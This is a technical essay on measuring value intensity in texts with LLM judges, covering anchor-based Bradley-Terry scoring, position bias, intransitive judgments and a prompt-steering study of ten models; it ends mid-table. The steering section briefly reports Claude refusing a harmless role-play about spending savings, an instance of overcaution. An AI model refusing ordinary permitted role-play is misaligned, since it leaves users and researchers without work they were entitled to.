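To score a reply, an LLM judge ranks it among five anchor texts, from most supportive of the value to most opposed. The anchors come from five bands across the scale, so a typical set has scores near +8, +4, 0, −4 and −8. The judge does this three times, with newly drawn anchors each time. The scorer then fits a Plackett-Luce model that holds the anchors at their database scores and estimates only the reply's score.

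Suppose the judge always places a reply between the anchors at +4 and 0. The best score for the reply is the one that makes this placement most probable:

| Trial score | Chance of losing to the +4 anchor | Chance of beating the 0 anchor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 95% | 73% | 70% |
| +2 | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| +3 | 73% | 95% | 70% |

The reply scores about +2. The full model includes the other three anchors, but they hardly change the score. If the judge instead placed the reply above the +4 anchor in one of the three rankings, its score would rise to about +3.4.

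A reply that comes first in every ranking has no finite best-fitting score, just like a text that never loses a comparison. The scorer gives it the score of the highest anchor it was ranked against, and gives a reply that always comes last a score just below that of its lowest anchor. The scorer is therefore least precise for the strongest replies, since two equally benevolent ones could get +7 and +9 because one happened to be ranked against stronger anchors.

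Kim and colleagues tested most of these settings. With three rankings, scores stabilized once each ranking contained at least four texts. With six texts per ranking, going beyond two rankings typically changed a score by less than 0.3 points. Drawing anchors from bands, or using the same anchors every time, gave stable scores after two or three rankings, while purely random anchors needed four or five. Three rankings of six texts gave scores within one point of a nearly converged reference.

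Those tests measure how quickly the scorer's results become consistent, not whether they are correct. Another test gives some reason to doubt that they are. When building the database, the researchers found that LLMs matched the human labels in ValueNet better by comparing pairs than by ranking sets of five, so they used pairs. The scorer instead uses sets of six because they need fewer requests.

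Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that, in comparisons between chatbots, the choice of anchor can matter as much as the choice of judge. They used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor and had an LLM judge compare the other models' answers with the anchor's. Middling models made the best anchors, and the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, made the worst. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better.

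Their anchors were whole models rather than texts, but the same reasoning applies. Because VALUEFLOW's anchors are spread out, most replies have one fairly close above and one fairly close below. Reading the distant anchors adds little. In the example, the anchors at +4 and 0 provide about 99 per cent of the information about the reply's score. An adaptive scorer could use one wide ranking to find the reply's rough position and then draw anchors closer to it.

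### Rankings against ratings

Kim and colleagues also had several LLMs score the same texts by direct rating and by ranking, for each of Schwartz's values. They compared how much the scores changed between models and between wordings of the prompt, and how well they agreed with ValueNet's labels:

| Measure | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Range between the highest and lowest model | 7.1 | 2.8 |
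| Scores that change sign between models | 48% | 29% |
| Change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with ValueNet on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with ValueNet on the order of pairs | 77.4% | 84.2% |

The first two rows are the weakest evidence, despite looking the most impressive, because they depend on how widely each method spreads its scores. Halving every score would cut the variance to a quarter without making the models agree any better. The rescaling formula probably has a similar effect, because it puts only the most extreme text at the end of the scale, whereas an LLM giving direct ratings can put many texts at −8 or +10. Correlations between the models would have been a fairer test.

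The agreement with ValueNet doesn't have this problem. Rankings put 15.8 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 22.6 per cent for ratings, so rankings made about 30 per cent fewer errors. This is good evidence that comparison helps with values. However, the ratings were plain numbers, and weighting them by probability, which did so well on the political datasets, might have reduced the difference.

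A 29 per cent rate of sign changes is still high. Some of these changes are trivial, as when an irrelevant text gets 0.2 from one model and −0.1 from another. Others reflect disagreement about what a text means. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues show five LLMs rating "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve" for benevolence at −10, −8, 0, 7 and 10. Some models probably gave more weight to the theft and others to the care for a father, and comparing texts doesn't remove that kind of disagreement.

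### The human study

Twenty-five people gave 2,000 direct ratings and made 1,500 other judgments, in which they compared pairs of texts or sorted texts into six levels of intensity.

The database scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average. Direct ratings from single LLMs were off by 2.1 (Qwen3) to 4.2 points (Phi-4 and Mistral-3.1), and the database score was closer to the human rating in 60 to 79 per cent of cases. However, a database score combines about 60 comparisons by five LLMs, while each direct rating came from one model. The average of five models' direct ratings would have been a fairer comparison.

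People agreed with the order of the database scores 85.3 per cent of the time when comparing pairs of texts. Kim and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how good this is. The database is about as good as another person if two people agree on 86 per cent of such pairs, but it makes many avoidable mistakes if they agree on 95 per cent.

People and the scorer chose the same level out of six for 60.8 per cent of texts and were at most one level apart for 86.7 per cent. The reported average distance of 0.46 levels doesn't fit these figures, because about 26 per cent of texts were one level off and 13 per cent were at least two levels off, which makes the average at least 0.52. The discrepancy is small, but the percentages are probably safer to use.

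The ratings and pairs also test the database more than the scorer. They show that people broadly accept the anchors' positions, which is necessary but not sufficient for scoring replies well.

In an indirect test, the researchers scored answers to survey questions for each value and used the scores to build value profiles of 22 demographic groups. They then asked LLMs to predict each group's most common answers. Adding the profile to a prompt that otherwise only named the group raised accuracy from 56.6 to 59.1 per cent with Qwen3 and from 51.2 to 55.7 per cent with Phi-4. The scores therefore contain some useful information about values, although the profiles also relied on a separate measure of which answers were relevant to which value.

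### Steering ten models

Kim and colleagues used the scorer to measure how far prompts can change the values a model expresses. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, 500 questions with and without an instruction to express a value. The instruction described a person who strongly or slightly valued something, or slightly or strongly rejected it. In a second version, the prompt contained sample texts from the database, and the model had to infer the user's values from them. A Gemma-3 model with 27 billion parameters judged the replies, because the order of the texts in a pair affected its choices least.

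The models fell into three groups. Phi-4 and Claude moved little, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral-3.1 moved further, and Grok 4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions. The sample texts produced the same order but smaller shifts at the extremes. Gemma-3 was judging its own replies, so its place in the top group needs checking with another judge. The researchers compared judges only on replies without steering, and found modest differences.

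Most models were easier to push towards a value than away from it. Hedonism scores rose readily but were hard to lower with negative instructions, while conformity scores hardly moved in either direction. Security scores mostly moved down, because the models already supported security strongly without any instruction.

Replies to one question show that a small shift can have different causes. The models had to play a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, then choose between donating to charity and buying a luxury they had been saving for. Claude refused the role because it might make harmful attitudes towards loved ones seem normal. Phi-4 suggested dividing the money. Both replies resist the instruction, but only the refusal reflects a safety rule. Across the study, Claude refused far more often than Phi-4 on benevolence and universalism, although both models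 were hard to steer. Qwen3 chose to donate, explaining that its values required it to act against the interests of the people it cared about. A judge that only checked for a donation would score this reply as benevolent, even though Qwen3 gave a reason opposed to benevolence.

The researchers also steered several values at once. The effects of instructions for two similar values roughly added up, but when the values were opposed, one usually outweighed the other. With five values, the one that the prompt described as strongly valued dominated the reply, and rejected values mostly moved towards neutral without becoming negative. In 100-turn conversations with Gemma-3 and Qwen3, the effect of an instruction about benevolence given only in the first turn gradually faded, slightly faster when the instruction was negative.

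Changing a model's internal activations instead of its prompt had limited effects in VALUEFLOW. *Steering Geometry* (2026), a later study, examined how steering one value affects the others. Some methods raised compatible values and lowered opposing ones, much as Schwartz's theory predicts. Other methods steered the target value about as well but showed little of this pattern.

### What a two-point gap implies

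VALUEFLOW's rescaling causes a problem when the scorer uses the anchors. In a Bradley-Terry model, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* sets it out, a researcher can shift all the scores without changing the choices that the model predicts, but stretching the scores changes those choices. Kim and colleagues justify the rescaling by saying that the choices determine the raw scores only "up to an affine transform", which would leave a researcher free to stretch the scores as well.

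The scorer still puts the stretched scores back into a choice model, which predicts that the judge will prefer the higher of two anchors two points apart 88 per cent of the time. That would be right only if the most extreme text in the pool had a raw score exactly 10 away from the average, because only then would the formula leave the gaps between scores unchanged. A text that far above the average would lose to an average text about once in 22,000 comparisons, and 60 comparisons are too few to establish that. With the paper's default fitting settings, a text that won all 60 of its comparisons against average opponents would have a raw score only about 5 above theirs. The formula would then double every gap, so the judge would prefer the higher of two anchors two points apart only about 73 per cent of the time.

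Kim and colleagues don't report how often the judges picked the higher-scored text at each gap, which could settle the question, but their human study allows a rough check. The average gap was 6.44 points in pairs where people agreed with the database and 2.80 where they disagreed. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its table is correct.) The average over all pairs was therefore about 5.9 points.

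Suppose the gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 11.8, which gives that average. If the scorer's assumption held for people, they would have agreed with the database on 94 per cent of pairs, and the disagreements would have had an average gap of only 1.2 points. The actual figures of 85 per cent and 2.8 points fit much better if each point is worth 0.4 units in the choice model instead of 1:

| Gap in points | Share choosing the higher text, as the scorer assumes | Share if a point is worth 0.4 units |
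|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% |
| 4 | 98% | 83% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 92% |

If small gaps were more common than large ones, the figure for two points would be about 71 per cent. The check concerns people, and the LLM judges may choose more consistently. Still, it agrees with the argument from the 60 comparisons, so the scorer very likely overestimates how far apart its anchors are.

This has little effect on the score of a single reply. The reply that always lands between +4 and 0 scores 2.1 with the smaller unit instead of 2.0. Its standard error increases more, from about 1.3 points to 2.1, even if the three rankings are independent. A researcher comparing two individual replies would therefore be overconfident, but averages over 500 questions would still be precise.

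Comparisons between values are more vulnerable because the most extreme text in each pool sets the scale for that value's scores. If the most extreme text for conformity lies twice as far from its pool's average as the one for benevolence, the same change in raw score will look half as large for conformity. This could partly explain the finding that conformity hardly moves. Kim and colleagues do warn that a steering level means a relative position within one value's range, not the same amount for every value.

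Pooling the judges causes a related problem. Suppose one LLM prefers text A to text B 95 per cent of the time and another prefers it 65 per cent of the time. Their raw gaps are 2.9 and 0.6, but pooling equal numbers of their choices gives 80 per cent and a gap of 1.4, which describes neither judge. The database pools five judges in this way, and the scorer then uses a single judge. *Who can we trust?* (2026) addresses this with a Bradley-Terry model that has an extra number for each LLM judge, measuring how sharply its choices respond to differences between texts.

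A researcher could avoid most of these problems by giving the scorer the raw scores and rescaling only the final result. It would also help to refit the gaps between anchors using choices made by the judge that will score the replies.

### Where zero falls

A score of 0 in VALUEFLOW marks the average of the pool, although the human raters were told to use 0 to mean neutral. If a researcher added 2,500 texts with a score of +6 to a pool of 10,000, the average would rise by 1.2 points, and an irrelevant text that used to score 0 would drop to about −1.2, even if the judges' decisions stayed the same.

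Balancing the supporting and opposing texts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the two sides can differ in strength. A pool of mild support and harsh opposition has an average below neutral, so an irrelevant text would get a positive score.

The evidence suggests that zero is about right for most values. When Kim and colleagues asked questions that had little to do with a value, the unsteered replies scored close to neutral. The average difference of 1.4 points from human ratings also makes a large shift across the whole database unlikely. For a single value, though, an average score of +1 or −1 would be weak evidence that a model supports or opposes it.

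### Short acts and long replies

Most of the anchors differ a lot from the replies they help to score. They are short descriptions of acts, usually without reasons, while the replies in the steering study argued for a choice in up to 100 words. For benevolence, "Rescuing people from concentration camps" scores +8.5, and a remark about not helping an old lady up scores −7.5. For justice, "reporting a cheater in college" scores +4.1.

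A judge who ranks model replies and reference texts together has to decide whether strength depends more on the size of the act described or on the force of the language. The prompt used to build the database doesn't specify which matters more. A reply to the watch question that warmly supports giving the whole sum to the hospice may express benevolence as forcefully as any text can, but rescuing people from a concentration camp is a far greater act than giving up a watch. If the judge goes by the size of the act, no reply to the watch question can reach the top of the scale, and models will seem less benevolent on everyday questions than on questions of life and death. If the judge goes by the force of the language, a passionate plea for a small favour could outrank the rescue.

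Descriptions of acts can also leave the writer's attitude unclear. A person who writes about stealing bread for a starving father may be defending the theft, confessing to it or just reporting it. A reply that recommends the theft shows the writer's attitude much more clearly.

The mismatch matters less for comparisons between models that answer the same questions, because every model's replies are scored against the same kind of anchors. It matters more for the claim that a reply scoring +4 expresses a value as strongly as an anchor scoring +4. To test that claim, researchers could ask people which expresses the value more strongly, a reply or an anchor with the same score. If the scores mean the same thing for both kinds of text, people should judge the reply stronger about half the time.

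A study of model replies could also build its anchors from model replies. A few hundred answers to varied questions, from several models and with different degrees of steering, would provide anchors of the right length and form. This set would be much smaller than VALUEFLOW's 10,000 texts per value, but the scorer uses only fifteen anchors for each reply, and people could check the whole set.

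## Intransitive judgments

In a circular triad, raters find text A more benevolent than text B, B more benevolent than C, and C more benevolent than A. No set of scores can reproduce those three choices. Scoring against anchor texts doesn't avoid the problem. If A is the only anchor, C scores higher than B because C beats A and B loses to A. But raters who compare B and C directly choose B.

A few circular triads appear in almost any large set of comparisons, usually because raters can hardly tell the texts apart. They are a problem for the scale only if they persist when raters repeat the comparisons.

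### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Raters don't always choose the same text, so researchers define transitivity by how often each text wins. Suppose A beats B in 75 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 60 per cent. Three conditions set a minimum for how often A should beat C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50 per cent.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least the smaller of the other two figures, here 60 per cent.
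- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the larger of them, here 75 per cent.

| A beats C | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | holds | holds | holds |
| 65% | holds | holds | fails |
| 55% | holds | fails | fails |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |

The Bradley-Terry model implies strong transitivity, because the gaps between its scores add up, so the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. In this case it predicts that A beats C 82 per cent of the time. The model is stricter than strong transitivity, which 76 per cent would satisfy.

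Under Thurstone's law, texts on a single scale can violate the strong form if one of them is ambiguous and so has a large spread. Suppose A, B and C have positions of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.5 for A and B and 2 for C. A then beats B 92 per cent of the time but beats C only 83 per cent of the time, although C is further away. Weak transitivity holds under Thurstone's law whatever the spreads, so a real violation of it is much stronger evidence that one scale isn't enough.

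### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a simple way to count the circular triads when a rater has compared every pair once. For *n* texts, where text *i* has *w*<sub>i</sub> wins,

circular triads = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − the sum of *w*<sub>i</sub>(*w*<sub>i</sub> − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triads. In every triad that isn't circular, exactly one text beats the other two, and a text with *w* wins does this in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triads. Subtracting these leaves the circular ones.

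Their coefficient of consistence compares the count with the largest possible one:

coefficient = 1 − circular triads / maximum

The maximum number of circular triads is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number of texts and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for an even number. The coefficient of consistence is 1 when there are no circular triads.

Suppose five replies have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins. They form ten triads. One reply beats the other two in 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9 of them, so the remaining triad is circular. It must consist of the three replies with two wins each, because the top reply beats all the others and the bottom one loses to all the others. Five replies can form at most 5 circular triads, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

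A rater who flipped a coin for each pair of five texts would average 0.5 and would reach 0.8 or more 23 per cent of the time, so this coefficient is less high than it sounds. With hundreds of texts, the same rater would average close to 0. Coefficients from studies with different numbers of texts therefore aren't comparable. Software from the University of Tübingen reports the count expected from random choices and a significance test alongside the coefficient.

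*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers who compare only a random sample of the pairs can still estimate the coefficient from the triads in which raters compared all three pairs. Such triads are often plentiful. Even VALUEFLOW's sparse comparisons should contain about 36,000 of them for each value, although these pool the choices of five LLMs. A chain in which each text is compared only with the next contains no such triads, so it can't reveal a cycle.

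A high coefficient also doesn't make the scores reliable or valid. A rater who followed a new random order each day would produce no circular triads within a day, but each day's scores would be unrelated to the previous day's. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder mismatch between consistency and stability in three small LLMs that ranked people for housing support and emergency care. On all four datasets, Llama-3-8B made the most consistent choices, but Qwen2.5-7B's rankings changed least between runs. An LLM judge that always picks the longer reply would have a perfect coefficient, but its scores would measure length instead of the value.

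### Cycles from noise

When three equally benevolent replies are compared in pairs, there are eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular. A single round therefore produces a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

Replies that differ also produce cycles. Suppose A beats B 75 per cent of the time, B beats C 75 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. These rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The chance of a cycle is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 in one direction and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90 in the other. Each comes to about 5.6 per cent, so a single round of the three comparisons produces a cycle about 11 per cent of the time, even though the replies lie on a single scale.

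For any three texts that fit the Bradley-Terry model, cycles in the two directions are equally likely. If one direction is much more common over many rounds, the texts do not fit the model, but they may still have a clear order. For example, if A beat C only 80 per cent of the time, cycles in one direction would be more than twice as common as in the other, but the win rates would still satisfy strong transitivity.

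A cycle is evidence against a single scale only if it persists when the comparisons are repeated. Suppose raters compare each pair of replies A, B and C 20 times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 14 times each. The best-fitting scores are all equal, and Bradley's test of fit gives a statistic of 9.9, well above the cut-off of 3.84. Three equal replies would produce a cycle this strong about once in 2,600 attempts. But a hundred equal replies form 161,700 triads, and about 60 would show a cycle this strong by chance. A researcher who finds a cycle by searching the data therefore needs new comparisons to confirm it.

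Testing all the pairs together avoids this search. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split the results into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder, then test whether the remainder is larger than chance would produce. In their simulations, their test detected cycles much better than tests based on Kendall and Babington Smith's count, which uses the winner of each pair but not the margin. They designed the tests mainly for results with a numerical margin, such as basketball scores, and found persistent cycles among NBA teams.

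Pokharel and colleagues also argue that LLM choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model in how the share of circular triads changes with list length. In a version of the model with evenly spaced texts, the share falls towards zero as the list gets longer, but in their LLM data it stayed flat. This is weak evidence, because they made the shorter lists by drawing items at random from the long one. A random subset of a list has the same expected share of circular triads as the whole list, whatever model the choices follow.

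### Cycles from reading order

Position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of its place on the page, can make three equal replies appear to form a cycle. If the page always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, a rater who picks the first text whenever the choice is close will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. Repeating the comparisons with the texts in the same order would produce the same cycle each time, making it look real.

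LLM judges often change their choice when the order of the two answers changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25 per cent of the pairs and Llama-3-8B on 76 per cent. Some of this inconsistency is probably random, since a model can also change its verdict when the order stays the same.

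The direction of the bias can depend on the task. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used LLMs to compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict depended on the order of the two texts, it favoured the first 97 per cent of the time for school texts and the second 97 per cent of the time for essays. A correction estimated on one task could therefore increase the bias on another.

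Position bias mostly affects close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same school text in both orders for 96 per cent of the pairs that teachers had placed furthest apart, but for only 66 per cent of the closest pairs. An order effect that multiplies the odds, as in the model Bradley describes, would produce this pattern, because doubling the odds often changes the choice between evenly matched texts but rarely does when one text is strongly preferred.

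### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles that neither noise nor position could explain. He offered Harvard students pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24, and the other three were evenly spaced between them. Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to ignore those small differences and choose the higher payoff, but to choose the better odds when the difference was large.

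Tversky picked eight of 18 students because they had already shown signs of this pattern. They compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks, with the positions of the gambles varied at random. Six of the students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violations were statistically significant for five. One chose each gamble over the next in 75 to 85 per cent of trials, but chose the last over the first in 85 per cent. Another described using exactly the rule that Tversky had in mind. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

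The cycles were less common when the probabilities were further apart. In a shorter test with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, replied that people can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever holding an intransitive preference. In their example, an advisor meets a student at whichever of two proposed places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days:

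| Day | Closest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

A judge chooses A over B on two days out of three, B over C on two out of three, and C over A on two out of three. Her choices form a cycle overall, but on any given day she has a consistent order.

If a person's order can change but is transitive on each occasion, the choice rates have to satisfy the triangle inequality:

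P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

The advisor's rates just pass the test, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, fails with a value of 1.1, even though these rates satisfy weak transitivity.

Regenwetter and his coauthors reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that violations of the inequality occurred no more often than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Twenty trials per pair are too few to settle much. For the student who reversed the first and last gambles, the choices among the first, third and last gambles give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1 by less than the standard error of about 0.17.

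Other work also weakens Tversky's case. Ranyard and Taylor write in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported him but later research cast doubt on the evidence. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any rule of the kind Tversky proposed.

The dispute matters more for theories of rational choice than for a scale of value intensity. If a cycle persists, one score per text can't describe the choices, whether the raters have cyclic preferences or switch between consistent orders. But the explanation affects what a researcher should do about the cycle.

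### A cycle in benevolence

Raters can also switch criteria when they compare texts on a value. Suppose a model plays the woman with the watch savings and describes what she will do:

- Reply A: "I love the patients at the hospice dearly, and I'll send each of them a card."
- Reply B: "I'm fond of my neighbour who is dying there, so I'll spend all my savings on a night nurse for her."
- Reply C: "I'll put half my savings towards a hospice minibus that anyone in the village can use."

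Reply A is the most explicit about caring, B costs the speaker the most, and C helps the most people. Their full ranks are:

| Reply | Explicit care | Cost to the speaker | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A rater who chooses the reply that wins on two of the three criteria will pick A over B for explicit care and the number of people helped, B over C for explicit care and cost, and C over A for cost and the number of people helped. This cycle doesn't come from noise or position bias, so repeating the comparisons will not remove it.

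Three equal groups of raters can also produce a cycle if each group judges by its own single criterion. Every rater ranks the texts consistently, but in the combined votes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The same happens if one rater uses a different criterion each day, like the advisor in her three buildings.

The Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score in each of these cases. Raters had a clear favourite in every pair, but someone who saw only the scores would conclude that they couldn't tell the replies apart.

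### How often LLM judges are intransitive

Reported rates of intransitivity among LLM judges run from 0 to 68 per cent, largely because researchers count different things.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often an LLM judge's preferences among three chatbots' answers to the same instruction were intransitive. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0 per cent of these triads were intransitive when the chatbots differed widely in quality, and 8.5 per cent when they were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 per cent whichever chatbots it compared, close to the 25 per cent that coin flips would give. For over 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three choices changed when the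 order of the answers was swapped.

Position bias explained part of GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity. Averaging over both orders gave 17 to 44 per cent fewer intransitive triads than showing each pair once in a random order. But some cycles remained even when all three choices were the same in both orders. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the rate of intransitive triads, probably because its choices in the two orders often cancelled out, leaving averages near 50–50.

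Cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions and compared whole chatbots, but smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model remained. For example, the judge found GPT-4-Turbo's own answers level with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but it won 72 per cent of the time. Rankings also depended on which chatbot served as the reference. When the researchers changed the reference, on average only 61 per cent of the chatbots kept their place, although closely matched ones would sometimes swap places by chance anyway.

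Measured rates of intransitivity rise when researchers allow ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order of the texts. A judge can then break transitivity without a cycle, by calling A and B equal, B and C equal, and A better than C. Most of the violations in the study involved ties. Such violations are often reasonable, because two differences that are too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

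Wang and colleagues also counted sets of answers instead of triads, and found that 15.2 per cent of sets of five contained at least one violation when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. A set of five contains ten triads, so the rate per triad could be as low as 2 per cent. Ties affect the classical coefficient too. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four triads among four texts can be inconsistent when a rater may declare ties, whereas Kendall and Babington Smith's maximum for four texts is two.

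To reduce the number of ties, TrustJudge adds up the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) over both orders and picks the most probable one. This cut the violations in sets of five from 15.2 to 4.4 per cent, but agreement with human-checked verdicts rose only from 80.4 to 81.6 per cent. Much of the apparent gain in consistency therefore came from breaking ties, which made the choices only slightly more accurate.

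*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to any group linked by a cycle, with order-dependent verdicts again counted as ties. A single tie can greatly raise this share. Suppose a judge puts seven answers in a perfectly consistent order, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which is shown first. That tie links the bottom of the list back to the top, so all seven answers count as intransitive because of one pair in 21.

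Feng and colleagues measured how many verdicts a judge would have to change to produce a consistent order, with ties allowed. For each of 650 questions, each of thirteen LLM judges compared every pair of six answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, needed 1.1 changes per question when the answers came from six models of different ability and 4.1 when all six came from the same model.

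Nearly all of these changes come from order effects rather than cycles. Each pair whose verdict depends on presentation order needs at least one change, and Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 3.75 such pairs per question in the harder test. At most about 0.3 changes per question therefore have another cause. For all thirteen models, order-dependent pairs account for roughly 90% or more of the changes.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were also switching criteria from pair to pair. They had an LLM write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair. Order-dependent verdicts fell by 16 per cent and the number of changes needed by 11 per cent. So switching criteria is probably part of the problem, though written criteria could also help by making the judge read more carefully.

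### When inconsistency harms a ranking

Brocai and Becker tested whether these inconsistencies make rankings less accurate. They had six LLMs compare 200 school texts and 200 student essays in both orders, then checked the resulting rankings against human ones. None of the reported triads contained a strict cycle. The intransitive ones all involved ties, mostly two ties and a win.

The reported percentages are consistent with totals of about 243 triads for the school texts and 225 for the essays, so strict cycles could still occur in up to about 1 per cent of triads. Counting order-dependent verdicts as ties also makes strict cycles rarer, because all three choices must stay the same when the order of the texts changes.

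Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, the measures of consistency had these rank correlations with the accuracy of the ranking:

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same choice in both orders, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Same choice in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 |
| Same choice in both orders, furthest quarter of pairs | 0.90 |
| Share of intransitive triads | −0.61 |

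Only the correlation for far-apart pairs was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. Twelve results are too few to dismiss a correlation of −0.61, so frequent intransitivity may still be a warning sign.

Gemma-3-4B is the clearest example of an inconsistent judge that ranks fairly well. It chose the same school text in both orders for only 22 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma could rarely separate similar texts, but it got enough of the easy pairs right to put the list in roughly the correct order.

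This follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If two texts have nearly the same score, each has about a 50 per cent chance of winning under the model, so a changed verdict hardly affects the fit. If their scores are far apart, a wrong verdict affects the fit much more, and repeated errors of this kind push the scores in the wrong direction. Brocai and Becker confirmed this with simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60 per cent of pairs. The judges whose errors fell mainly on far-apart pairs produced much worse rankings.

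Studies of value intensity will sometimes depend more on close pairs. If one model writes twenty replies to the same question, most of them may express benevolence about equally strongly. A judge like Gemma-3-4B could still pick out a callous reply, but it would be of little use for detecting a small change in benevolence after new training.

### Handling noise, position and persistent cycles

Isolated cycles should stay in the data. The Bradley-Terry model allows for them, and deleting choices that conflict with the majority makes the results look more certain than they are. Yu and colleagues deleted about a fifth of an LLM judge's choices to remove inconsistencies, then trained a smaller judge on the rest. The share of answers in cyclic groups fell from 64 to 51 per cent, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Comparing each text with a larger number of others is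 a better use of effort.

To deal with position bias, researchers should show the judge every pair in both orders and keep both verdicts. They can average the judge's probabilities or, if it gives none, count a reversed verdict as half a win for each text. They should also report how often verdicts reverse for pairs whose texts differ widely in how strongly they express the value. A judge that often reverses its verdicts on those pairs probably needs replacing. Combining several models can help a little. In Feng and colleagues' tests, panels of three LLMs were 2 to 15 per cent more consistent than their best member, while debates between copies of one model usually reduced consistency.

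Checking for persistent cycles requires a separate small study, because most designs compare each pair only once or twice. A researcher could choose 50 triads of replies with similar scores and collect 20 comparisons per pair, half in each order. This takes 3,000 comparisons and would have about a 75% chance of detecting a cycle with two-to-one majorities. If the rater is an LLM, the 20 comparisons should come from several models or differently worded prompts rather than identical runs.

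When a cycle persists, the researcher should next look at each rater's choices separately. If the raters are individually consistent but disagree with each other, they probably use different criteria, and the researcher can fit a separate scale for each group of raters who agree. If individual raters' own choices form a cycle, the question needs a clearer rule. For the three replies about the hospice, the instructions could tell raters to judge how much the speaker is willing to give up, and to ignore how warmly she writes and how many people she helps. The researcher should write this rule instead of leaving it to an LLM judge, because the rule determines what the scores measure. If no single rule captures the value, each criterion needs its own scale.

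## What the numbers on the scale mean

The replies that give the hospice all, most or half of the woman's savings have Bradley-Terry scores of 1.10, 0 and −1.10. The third reply supports benevolence despite its negative score, since it gives away half of her savings. Separate evidence is needed for each of the claims that the first reply expresses more benevolence than the second, that the two gaps in benevolence are equal, and that a reply with a negative score opposes benevolence.

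Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent:

| Scale | Changes that do no harm | Stevens's example | A claim of this type about texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | swapping labels | numbers on football players | This text is about tradition. |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | A is stronger than B. |
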